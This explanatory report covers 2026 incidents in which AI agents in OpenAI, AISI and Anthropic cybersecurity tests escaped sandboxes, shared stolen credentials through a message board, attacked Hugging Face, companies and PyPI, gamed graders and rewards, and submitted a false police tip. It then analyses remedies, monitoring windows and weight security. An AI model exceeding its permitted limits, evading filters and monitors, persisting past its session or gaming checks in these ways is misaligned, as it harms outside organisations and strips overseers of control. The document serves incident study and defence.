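On 4 July, heavy agent traffic knocked out the package service. Staff who investigated the next day found an administrator account, repositories and added programs that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version went online early on 6 July. It blocked the known flaws and no longer had the shared password the agents had used. The rebuild also wiped the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

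The repairs held at first. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. But at 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached a public website through it, and by 16:01 agents were again leaving each other messages, using a new method.

On 9 July an agent took full control of the machine hosting its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network filter blocked the attempt. The agent then got out by exploiting the package service, which the filter had to let it reach.

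The later agents got out because the rebuilt service still linked the sandboxes to the internet, and one new flaw was enough to reopen the path. They could not use the earlier agents' messages or passwords, which had not survived the shutdown. The research model had also been trained during the weeks when agents had the first board and their first internet access. OpenAI believes that this training reinforced the habit of looking for both, and wiping a server would not remove such a habit because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

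It is hard to tell how much each of these contributed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks. They found that agents started two boards independently on 8 July. The agent that set up the main board at about 23:00 did not know about the other, which was several hours older. Training may have made the idea come easily to both agents, or the idea may come easily to any agent that is stuck and has only one shared service to try.

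### Footholds outside OpenAI

By Wijk and colleagues' count, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in these tests used the main board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the board. Within hours the agents had found a general way to work out the expected answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to check how they had reached those answers. They went to Hugging Face mainly to learn about that grader. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

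On the way, they gained access to several systems that OpenAI did not own. On 9 July they took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. The same day they found a leaked password for an account at a storage company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and began keeping stolen data and attack programs there. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board, where any agent that read it could use them, including agents started later.

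From 11 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets at Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to one of the company's clusters (groups of machines that work as one system), took internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent also installed a program on the workers that kept collecting new commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. If every agent had stopped, this program would have received no new commands from them, but it would have kept running until Hugging Face removed it. Anyone else who could write to that dataset could also have given it commands.

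### Runs that ended on 12 July

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the attack's main coordinators had gone by early that day. The investigators think some outside process ended the runs, because no agent had mentioned a shared deadline, but they do not know what that process was. The stoppage still gives some idea of what happens when most of a group of attacking agents is suddenly cut off.

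The agents' activity fell from 7,677 actions on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which takes its counts from Hugging Face's own reconstruction. Messages about Hugging Face on the board also dropped. These declines are the incident's best evidence that stopping agents at the source works. None of the reports describes an agent copying its weights to another company's machines, so an agent whose run had ended could not plan anything further.

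However, the size of the fall is a poor guide to how well a shutdown works. The daily count had already dropped by 70 per cent between 9 and 10 July with no known shutdown. Wijk and colleagues also attribute the decline after 12 July partly to the agents finding nothing useful about the grader. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, which would have lowered that day's count in any case.

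Stopping most of a group of agents leaves the rest with everything the group has shared. The agents that were still running had the stolen credentials, the footholds and the board, and they did serious damage. According to OpenAI's timeline, they took more credentials from Hugging Face machines in four regions on the afternoon of 12 July and joined the company's private network that evening. At 00:50 on 13 July, more than 23 hours after the mass exit, they were downloading its source code.

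Several agents also left scripts in their sandboxes that would report to the board once the grader started. An agent's run normally ended when it submitted an answer, so it could never see how the grader worked. On 11 July one of these scripts sent back the beginning of the command that launched the grader, although the agent that wrote it had already finished. Wijk and colleagues classed 351 messages on the board as part of this scheme.

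The board served as a memory that remained after any single agent ended. The agent that founded it passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a larger budget. When a sandbox crashed and reverted to an earlier state, the agent inside lost its recent memory, but its messages were still on the board. Rolling back an agent therefore erased less than it would have if the agent had been working alone.

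Wijk and colleagues' findings on the board are detailed but narrow in scope. OpenAI chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. They did not cover the earlier events in training, the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July, or the clean-up, so the evidence for those is OpenAI's own account. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

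The three investigators estimate that their roughly 1,300 transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of what agents did on the board from 7 to 13 July. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contain commands that agents had disguised as other commands, in small tests meant to fool the grader. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. They saw no sign that it lied but could not rule it out. Their counts of agents and messages are probably sound, since they come from fairly simple searches, but their explanation of the agents' behaviour depends much more on the model's reading.

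### The lock-out of 13 July

Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not know whose agents were responsible. On 13 July it cut off the agents' access and asked Modal to close the hijacked application to them. Several agents noticed. One found that its credential no longer worked and warned the others on the board that this route was closed.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reports that the company also fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It then started replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised its users to replace theirs. It hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police.

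Hugging Face could do nearly all of this alone and without identifying the attacker, because it controlled the machines and had issued the credentials. It could not stop the agents. OpenAI could have stopped them, but did not yet know they were involved. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was affected.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 attacker actions with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained many real attack commands. The company then used an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

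Meanwhile the agents had returned to OpenAI's package service. On the morning of 13 July they stole its signing key, the secret it uses to tell genuine credentials from forged ones, and made themselves administrators again. Hugging Face's lock-out did not affect this, and OpenAI did not notice for another six days.

### Keys that another model found

On 19 July, agents in a separate test run found the signing key in a part of the package service that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The earlier agents had left it there, along with code for forging credentials and what was needed to decrypt the key. The new agents used these to forge an administrator credential, and the service accepted it.

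These agents ran on another internal model with different final training, so shutting down the first research model on 13 July would not have prevented this. They didn't need a hidden program either. As OpenAI points out, agents that can make new administrator credentials whenever they want have no reason to keep anything running on the target. A malware scan would have found little, and deleting the forged accounts would have achieved little while the key still worked.

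This resembles Turla's use of old Andromeda infections, except that the gap there was years and here it was only six days. The new agents may also have taken over other things. Wijk and colleagues noticed that a later wave of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted the first wave's method for proving who had written a message. The researchers did not follow this up because it fell outside the period they were studying.

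The new administrator access let the agents move much further into OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, took control of the machine running the package service and created another administrator account. They gained full control of a research cluster and opened public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal network to the internet. Outsiders can use openings like these after the agents have gone.

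### Clearing up after the agents

The last agent action in OpenAI's timeline was at 17:34 on 19 July, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs. The clean-up took much longer. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and shut down six sets of programs that agents had started. They wiped and reinstalled the compromised machines, and began rebuilding the whole cluster along with its database and storage.

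Staff had to rebuild the storage because it held altered software as well as keys. Agents had replaced a trusted software image in the package service with their own. Any new test machine that asked for the trusted image could have received and run the agents' version, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. Restarting the service alone would have left the altered image in place.

Some credentials would also have lasted a long time if nobody had dealt with them. On 9 July the service had issued agents with access tokens that were valid for a year, far longer than a test of a few days needs. The tokens gave only anonymous access, and later attempts to turn them into administrator access failed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that credentials expire when the job ends, which would have made these tokens useless without anyone having to find them.

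The account at Organization 1 was harder to deal with because it belonged to one of that company's users. OpenAI saved the agents' files there as evidence, then arranged to have the public ones taken down. The files included Hugging Face credentials, which OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack. If OpenAI had deleted the files unread, it might have taken longer to make the connection.

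The flaws in the package service affected every company that uses it, and only JFrog could fix the software for all of them. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reports that JFrog released a new version whose release notes list eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

### Locking down the weights

Stopping the tests left the research model's weights where they were, so anyone with access to OpenAI's research systems could have started the model again. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work involving this family of models and restricted access to the weights. Two days later it stopped training and running the model and any models derived from it. On 29 July it found that another checkpoint from the same family, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, was still in light use, and shut that down too. The company moved the checkpoints to restricted storage,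 deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

OpenAI took ten days after the decisive alert to find that last checkpoint, even though it was on the company's own network and nobody was trying to hide it. Copies that a thief had taken elsewhere would be much harder to find.

The reason for locking up the weights is that they may encode the behaviour that led to the incident. In July and August OpenAI searched its training records for earlier signs of the same behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without looking at the original. It exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp but had no tool for setting the time. It took full control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

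Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so each such success would have nudged the model towards trying similar things again. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings beyond permitted limits during one training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

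These measurements fit OpenAI's explanation but don't prove it. OpenAI made them after the event, with monitors it had tuned to find this kind of behaviour, and did not compare the model with one trained without the flawed tasks. OpenAI itself says the reinforcement "may have contributed". In a test it built afterwards, models could become more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. A habit of this kind is a tendency that some settings bring out, unlike a scheduled job, which runs by itself.

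Nothing done to a server removes what a model has learned in training. The rebuild of 5 July removed the board, the accounts and the passwords, but OpenAI then started new runs of a model that had learned in training how useful a board could be. Of the lasting effects an agent can have, changes to later models had the least direct evidence. The OpenAI case adds some. The effect came through training, which rewarded the agents' successes before anyone had looked at how they achieved them, rather than through public web pages.

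### The UK institute's tests

In a second case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs in which agents running on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. No agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. Out-Law, a legal news service, adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

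In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code, then used fake accounts to urge the project's maintainer to accept it. According to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026), the agent based these accounts on real people and rewrote its earlier posts when a bystander called the code malicious.

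On the morning of 28 July, a security alert showed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, AISI's staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the agents had been acting on the internet since 25 July. Their proposed code, fake accounts and messages to strangers were on other people's systems, so they remained after the machines were isolated. AISI needed GitHub to remove what had been left on its site and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

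Some of these leftovers had already helped other agents. One agent had posted public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the notes and used the accounts. Within a fortnight, two organisations with different models, tests and networks had each seen an agent carry on with what an earlier agent had left when its run ended. In AISI's case the material was on a public website, so wiping the test machines between runs would not have removed it.

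AISI found no resulting harm, which it credits partly to people outside its control. The maintainer refused the malicious change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment built for such files. This isolation worked even though AISI had none at the source.

The figures do not show how often agents misbehave in general, because most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and AISI warns that it saw few events under unusual conditions. Errors in the set-up had also led agents in some runs to conclude that they could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. Agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had all the instructions they needed, so the errors do not fully explain the behaviour. Constantin counts at least four such disclosures within a month, including two further OpenAI incidents that the company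 reported on the same day as AISI, and others involving Anthropic's models.

### Remedies by kind

The three organisations' remedies fall into four groups. Isolation here includes stopping an agent's run or closing a channel it used. Revocation means cancelling accounts and credentials. Rebuilding covers repairs and removing what the agent left on an organisation's own machines. The fourth group covers anything someone else had to do.

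| Kind of remedy | OpenAI | Hugging Face | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Took the package service offline on 5 July; from 19 July stopped the tests, disabled 311 repositories, blocked outbound traffic and removed the package service from the test environment; locked down the weights | Cut off the agents' access on 13 July; set stricter limits on what can run on its clusters | Ended all runs and isolated the machines; disabled internal access to the most capable models |
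| Revocation | Agents' credentials on 5 July; 22 administrator accounts on 20 July | Stolen credentials, then other secrets as a precaution | None reported |
| Rebuilding | Package service on 6 July; compromised machines, cluster, database and storage from 20 July | Flaws fixed; footholds removed; compromised machines rebuilt | None reported |
| Help from outsiders | JFrog corrected its software; Hugging Face had already revoked stolen credentials; files came down from Organization 1; the security company CrowdStrike checked the findings | Modal closed the hijacked application; forensic specialists investigated | GitHub removed leftovers and notified users; a maintainer rejected the code |

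Isolation was enough on AISI's own machines because its agents had not attacked them. OpenAI needed all four kinds. On 5 July it used the first three on the package service, but they failed within three days because it restored the service with the same internet connection and gave the same model access to it. On 20 July it blocked all outbound traffic from the test environment and then permanently removed the service. OpenAI reports no further agent activity after that. It took so many steps at once that nobody can say which were necessary, but removing the indirect path is the clearest difference between the two attempts.

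The outsiders' work was the least predictable. Hugging Face, GitHub and the maintainer all acted in time, and two of the three noticed the problem before the agents' operators did. An operator can prepare by keeping a list of every outside service its agents contact, so that it knows whom to call. OpenAI had no such list on 13 July and learned of some of the affected companies from files the agents had left behind.

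### OpenAI's later isolation measures

Most of the changes OpenAI announced in August are meant to close indirect paths. High-risk tests are no longer allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service that has access. Code a model writes in these tests must run in a virtual machine, which separates it from the host computer better than the earlier sandboxes did. Network controls apply independently at the sandbox and at the cluster, so an agent that gets past the first set still has to get past the second. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services, and has added controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits.

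The design assumes that agents will break into something. OpenAI says it aims to leave few or no ways out of a cluster, even if agents take over all of it. This is a sounder starting point than in July, when the safety of the whole arrangement depended on a package service having no undiscovered flaws. It is harder to judge from outside whether the new controls are independent. Two filters that share a password store or an administrator account can fail together, and on 19 July agents read 956 secrets from one store, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring.

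OpenAI is also building tools that let responders halt every test of a given type at once, and it now uses automated monitors to read models' reasoning during training and tests. It calculates that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI had used the incident to improve the monitors. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they had decided to let a run continue.

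OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models while it strengthened and tested its research systems, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. High-risk tests can still use a store of saved web pages when a task needs one, and OpenAI may allow other research work, case by case, to fetch live pages through the same service. Agents will therefore still share a service that has internet access. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack the new controls regularly to find flaws before the agents under test do.

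## Studies of speed: how much can happen in a short unmonitored window

Isolating a machine limits only the harm that would come afterward, so the total damage depends partly on how long isolation takes. An unmonitored window is a period when a system can act without any person or automatic monitor checking in time to stop it. A worm, human intruders and AI agents have all shown how much can happen in such a window.

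### Detecting, deciding and cutting off

The window starts when a harmful action begins and lasts as long as it takes to detect the action, decide to stop the system, and for the stop to take effect. At OpenAI on 19 July, responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another case, in which a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a credential for Anthropic's models, then used the models outside their assigned work. Their access lasted several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. An outside tip arrived in April 2026, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Even if the access had lasted only two weeks, more than 99 per cent of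 it came before Anthropic knew, so cutting the contractors off faster would have shortened it by 90 minutes at most.

Deciding whether to stop a system can be slow because alerts are often false and stopping disrupts legitimate work. An operator can speed up the decision by settling in advance which alerts justify a stop without further discussion. Software can then stop the system automatically, but if it does so by mistake, it interrupts work with nobody there to overrule it.

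### Lapses in monitoring and lapses in isolation

If the program that checks an agent's commands crashes overnight while the agent's sandbox has no outside connection, the agent may damage its test data or leave code for the next run. Nothing reaches an outsider unless somebody reconnects the sandbox or carries a file out of it. Staff can wipe the sandbox in the morning and lose a night's work.

A lapse in isolation is more serious, because it gives the agent a route to other people's systems. If monitoring still works, staff may stop the agent early, and they will at least know what left the isolated hardware. If monitoring has lapsed too, the agent can change machines that the operator doesn't control, and months may pass before anyone traces the changes to the agent.

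After a lapse in monitoring, it can be hard to tell whether isolation failed too, since monitoring is also how an operator detects such a failure. A log of outgoing connections can settle the question if it is kept on a separate machine that the agent cannot alter. Without such a log, the operator has to treat a lapse in monitoring as a possible lapse in isolation.

### Ten minutes in January 2003

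The Slammer worm began infecting computers shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The researchers' preliminary announcement to network operators, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003), reported at least 75,000 infected machines.

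At its initial pace, Slammer would have grown from one infected machine to 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes. The real outbreak took longer because the spread slowed. After about three minutes the worm was trying more than 55 million addresses a second, and many networks had no capacity left for more of its traffic. Slammer had no malicious payload, but this traffic alone disabled database servers and cut sites off from the internet.

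An earlier worm, Code Red, infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, but the number of infected machines took 37 minutes to double. At that rate, growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about ten hours, which gives people time to notice and respond. Slammer left almost no time for this, and Moore and colleagues judged in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that human response was ineffective.

Like the longer-lived outbreaks, Slammer is better evidence about code an agent might release than about a large model copying itself. Only defences that are already in place, or that act automatically within seconds, can substantially reduce the number of machines infected by something that spreads like Slammer.

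### Human intruders

Human intruders move through a network more slowly than a worm, but usually much faster than their victims detect them. The best-known figures come from security companies, which sell defences against intruders and see mainly their own customers' networks. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first access to their first move to another machine. For criminal intrusions in 2024, it reported an average of 48 minutes and a fastest time of 51 seconds. Mandiant measures "dwell time", the number of days an intruder is present before anyone detects them, and reported a median of 11 days for the same year.

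Eleven days is 330 times as long as 48 minutes. The two companies studied different sets of intrusions, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but even if either figure were far off, intruders would still have much more time than they need to move. Dwell times also exclude undiscovered intrusions. Criminals who demand a ransom announce themselves, which shortens the median dwell time without any improvement in detection.

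### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published a week later, covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same target.

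The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a machine on a fictional network to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environments. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left internet access open without either company knowing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point because there was no working barrier for the models to escape from.

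Anthropic considers the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 the most serious in its impact. The exercise's fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

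In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

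PyPI's own security systems automatically removed the package after an hour, long before Anthropic knew it existed, but this didn't undo its effects on the 15 systems or recover the credentials. If the downloads had been evenly spaced, removing the package after ten minutes would have limited them to two or three. There would probably have been more, because automatic scanners tend to fetch new packages soon after they appear. Cutting off the model just after it uploaded the package would have kept it from using the stolen credentials, but the package would still have run wherever somebody installed it.

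An internal research model caused the remaining incident. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 real ones and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise.

### Months between the action and its discovery

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review, as soon as it saw transcripts suggesting internet access. By the next day, a Friday, it had identified all three incidents, and on Monday it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. But the earliest incident had gone undetected for at least twelve weeks. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the activity.

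The first search also missed a case. In September, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. The company found this in August while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, so detection took at least six months. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

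Each run in these incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the models did not have months to act, and no stop in July could have interrupted them. The late discovery did allow the effects of the runs to last longer. The owner of a stolen credential, for example, has no reason to replace it before learning of the theft. Opus 4.7 also deleted records, according to Anthropic's September account. Many organisations keep backups for a limited time, so a deletion that is easy to reverse in the first week may be permanent three months later.

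In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning treated the real internet as part of a simulation. By September, it thought this reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue. When researchers gave Mythos 5 stronger evidence that its surroundings were real, it mostly kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns from the same points. Operators therefore can't count on a model to stop on its own during an unmonitored window.

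### The false police tip

A smaller incident took more than two months to come to light. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated exercise in which it invented tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, with a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted a message claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page gave none. The model's instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

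Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October by their account, or 8 October by its own. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay passed before Anthropic discovered the tip, and reporting it took only another nine or ten days.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had already marked the tip as spam and that nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only from Anthropic. If the tip had reached a detective, stopping the model a second after it submitted the tip would have been too late. Only someone at the receiving end could then have kept it from misleading an investigation.

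Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other behaviour. Models used a software flaw to run commands on an outside server, reached data behind a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. By Anthropic's own assessment, the cases found so far, some of which involved US government websites, had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

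### Checking an action before it runs

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally it had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. Such a review can find a break-in only after it has happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now uses a classifier, a program that checks each action for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. If the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

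Anthropic has also asked outside testers of models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards to monitor those models continuously, and to check before every test that the environment has no internet access by default. That check would have addressed the cause of the July incidents. In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny adds that when Anthropic tested new blocking tools, they stopped all the cases in the October report.

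Blocking an action in advance leaves no window, but only if the classifier recognises the action. Tests on known incidents probably overstate the classifier's accuracy, because developers can adjust it to those incidents. According to Anthropic's September results, another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the PyPI attack. The model repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, and this misled the monitor too.

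### Rare events across many runs

The benefit of a shorter window depends on the kind of harm. In a first example, with invented numbers, an operator runs 1,000 agents at once. Each causes an irreversible event once every 100,000 hours on average, so together they average 0.01 events an hour.

Assume that events are independent and that the rate stays constant. To find the chance that nothing happens, divide the window into many short intervals and multiply together the chances of getting through each one. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches exp(−0.01*t*), where *t* is the length of the window in hours and exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one event is therefore

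P = 1 − exp(−0.01*t*).

The chance is 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 1 per cent, for a one-hour window and 1 − exp(−0.24), or about 21 per cent, for a 24-hour window. Shortening the window reduces the risk roughly in proportion, so the chance for one minute is about 1 in 6,000.

Even a very short window carries some risk, because the event is as likely to happen in the first second as in any other. The risk also adds up over repeated windows. If this operator leaves the agents unmonitored for an hour every day, the chance of at least one event in a year is about 97 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for one minute a day.

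A classifier that blocks harmful actions in advance lowers the rate of those actions, not the length of the unmonitored window. If it caught 99 per cent of the events in this example, the risk over 24 hours would fall from 21 per cent to about 0.24 per cent. Guaranteeing that no such event occurs requires making the action impossible. Isolation can do that for the connections it removes, provided it was in place before the agent started.

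Nobody knows how often current agents take unauthorised actions, and the available counts differ widely. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. AISI, which had deliberately given its agents internet access, found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122. Anthropic's figure probably understates the risk for an agent that does have internet access, because the review covered every run in which a model might have had it.

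The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Four of Anthropic's six runs shared one exercise and one target, and a single configuration error can expose every run that uses the same environment. At the same average rate, clustering makes it less likely that a given window contains any event, but when one event happens, others are likely to happen with it.

### Effects that double

The second example, also with invented numbers, is something that copies itself, doubling in number every 30 minutes. Starting from one copy, there are 2^(2*t*) copies after *t* hours, which is 4 after one hour and 4,096 after six. Responding after one hour instead of six therefore leaves about a thousandth as many copies to find. The last half-hour of a six-hour delay adds 2,048 copies, half the total.

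| Window | Chance of at least one irreversible event, 1,000 runs | Copies of something that doubles every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.5% | 2 |
| 1 hour | 1% | 4 |
| 6 hours | 6% | 4,096 |
| 24 hours | 21% | About 280 trillion, if nothing limited growth |

The last figure is impossible, because anything that copies itself runs out of suitable machines or network capacity. A fast response matters most before growth reaches that limit. Responding to Slammer in one hour instead of six would have prevented almost no infections, because the worm had infected nearly all vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

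The calculation also assumes that the response stops every copy, whereas isolating the original machine stops only one. Suppose an operator cuts off the original after an hour but misses three copies elsewhere. If those copies continue to double every half-hour, there will be 3,072 of them five hours later, three-quarters as many as if nobody had intervened. For effects that spread like this, the time to cut off has to include the time needed to find the other copies.

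### Rebuilding after a gap in the records

When records of an agent's actions are missing or unreliable, finding no harm is weak evidence that there was none. The agent might have done nothing during the gap, or it might have left a hidden program that the search missed. If it controlled the machine, it could also have changed the logs or the tools that investigators use to inspect the machine.

A third invented example shows why responders may rebuild a machine that looks clean. If there is a 1 per cent chance that an agent left a hidden program, and an inspection would find four out of five such programs, there is still about a 0.2 per cent chance that one is there after an inspection finds nothing. If such a program would cost the company $10 million, leaving the machine alone has an expected cost of about $20,000. Rebuilding it for $10,000 is cheaper, assuming the new installation comes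 from a clean source.

Credentials are even harder to inspect. Copying a password doesn't change the original, so the owner has no damage to find. A login log may show that a thief has used the password, but not that someone is holding it for later. Responders therefore replace credentials without waiting for evidence of theft. They should do this after rebuilding the machine, or from a different one, because a program still hidden on the compromised machine could read the new credentials too.

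How much work responders face depends on what the agent could have reached during the gap. If only monitoring lapsed, and a separate network log shows that nothing left the sandbox, wiping the sandbox may be enough. If isolation may have lapsed too, responders have to consider every machine the agent could have reached and every credential it could have read. If the agent had access to a shared password store, the company might have to replace hundreds of credentials, even if the agent never opened the store.

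Responders also need to know when the gap began so they can restore from a copy made before it. The same applies to training a model. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs that Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards during reinforcement learning. It discarded three days of training and resumed from weights saved before the model had learned the behaviour. Without knowing reliably when the behaviour began, the company would have had to discard more training or risk restoring weights that already had the problem.

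Good records can greatly narrow this work, even when nobody reads them in time. Anthropic used its transcripts to trace break-ins months later and tell specific organisations what the models had done to them. The tests had also run on dedicated machines with no access to the company's sensitive systems or customer data, which limited what it had to check in its own systems. Its first search still missed the January incident, so a complete archive helps only if investigators search the right part of it.

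## Security standards and arithmetic: what isolation can guarantee for model weights

A model's weights are easier to guard than its actions, mainly because the weights are so large. An agent can do lasting harm with a message of a few hundred bytes. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, the weights of a leading model already took up terabytes that year. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, and copying that much takes time and shows up in network traffic. The owner can also keep the weights in a few places and seldom needs to move them out.

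Customers and most staff never need a copy of a model's weights, so a device that only counts outgoing bytes can keep a thief from taking the whole model. Guarding against harmful actions, by contrast, requires judging content, and no filter can sort every harmful output from every harmless one.

### How long a transfer takes

Transfer time is the size of the data in bits divided by the rate in bits per second. A 256-bit encryption key takes about 26 seconds at 10 bits per second, a rate some of the laboratory covert channels reached. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, which takes about 254 years at 1,000 bits per second and about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, an ordinary speed for an office network.

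| Route | Bits per second | 256-bit key | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow covert channel | 10 | 26 seconds | About 25,400 years |
| Fast covert channel | 1,000 | A quarter of a second | About 254 years |
| Ordinary network connection | 1 billion | Under a millionth of a second | About 2.2 hours |

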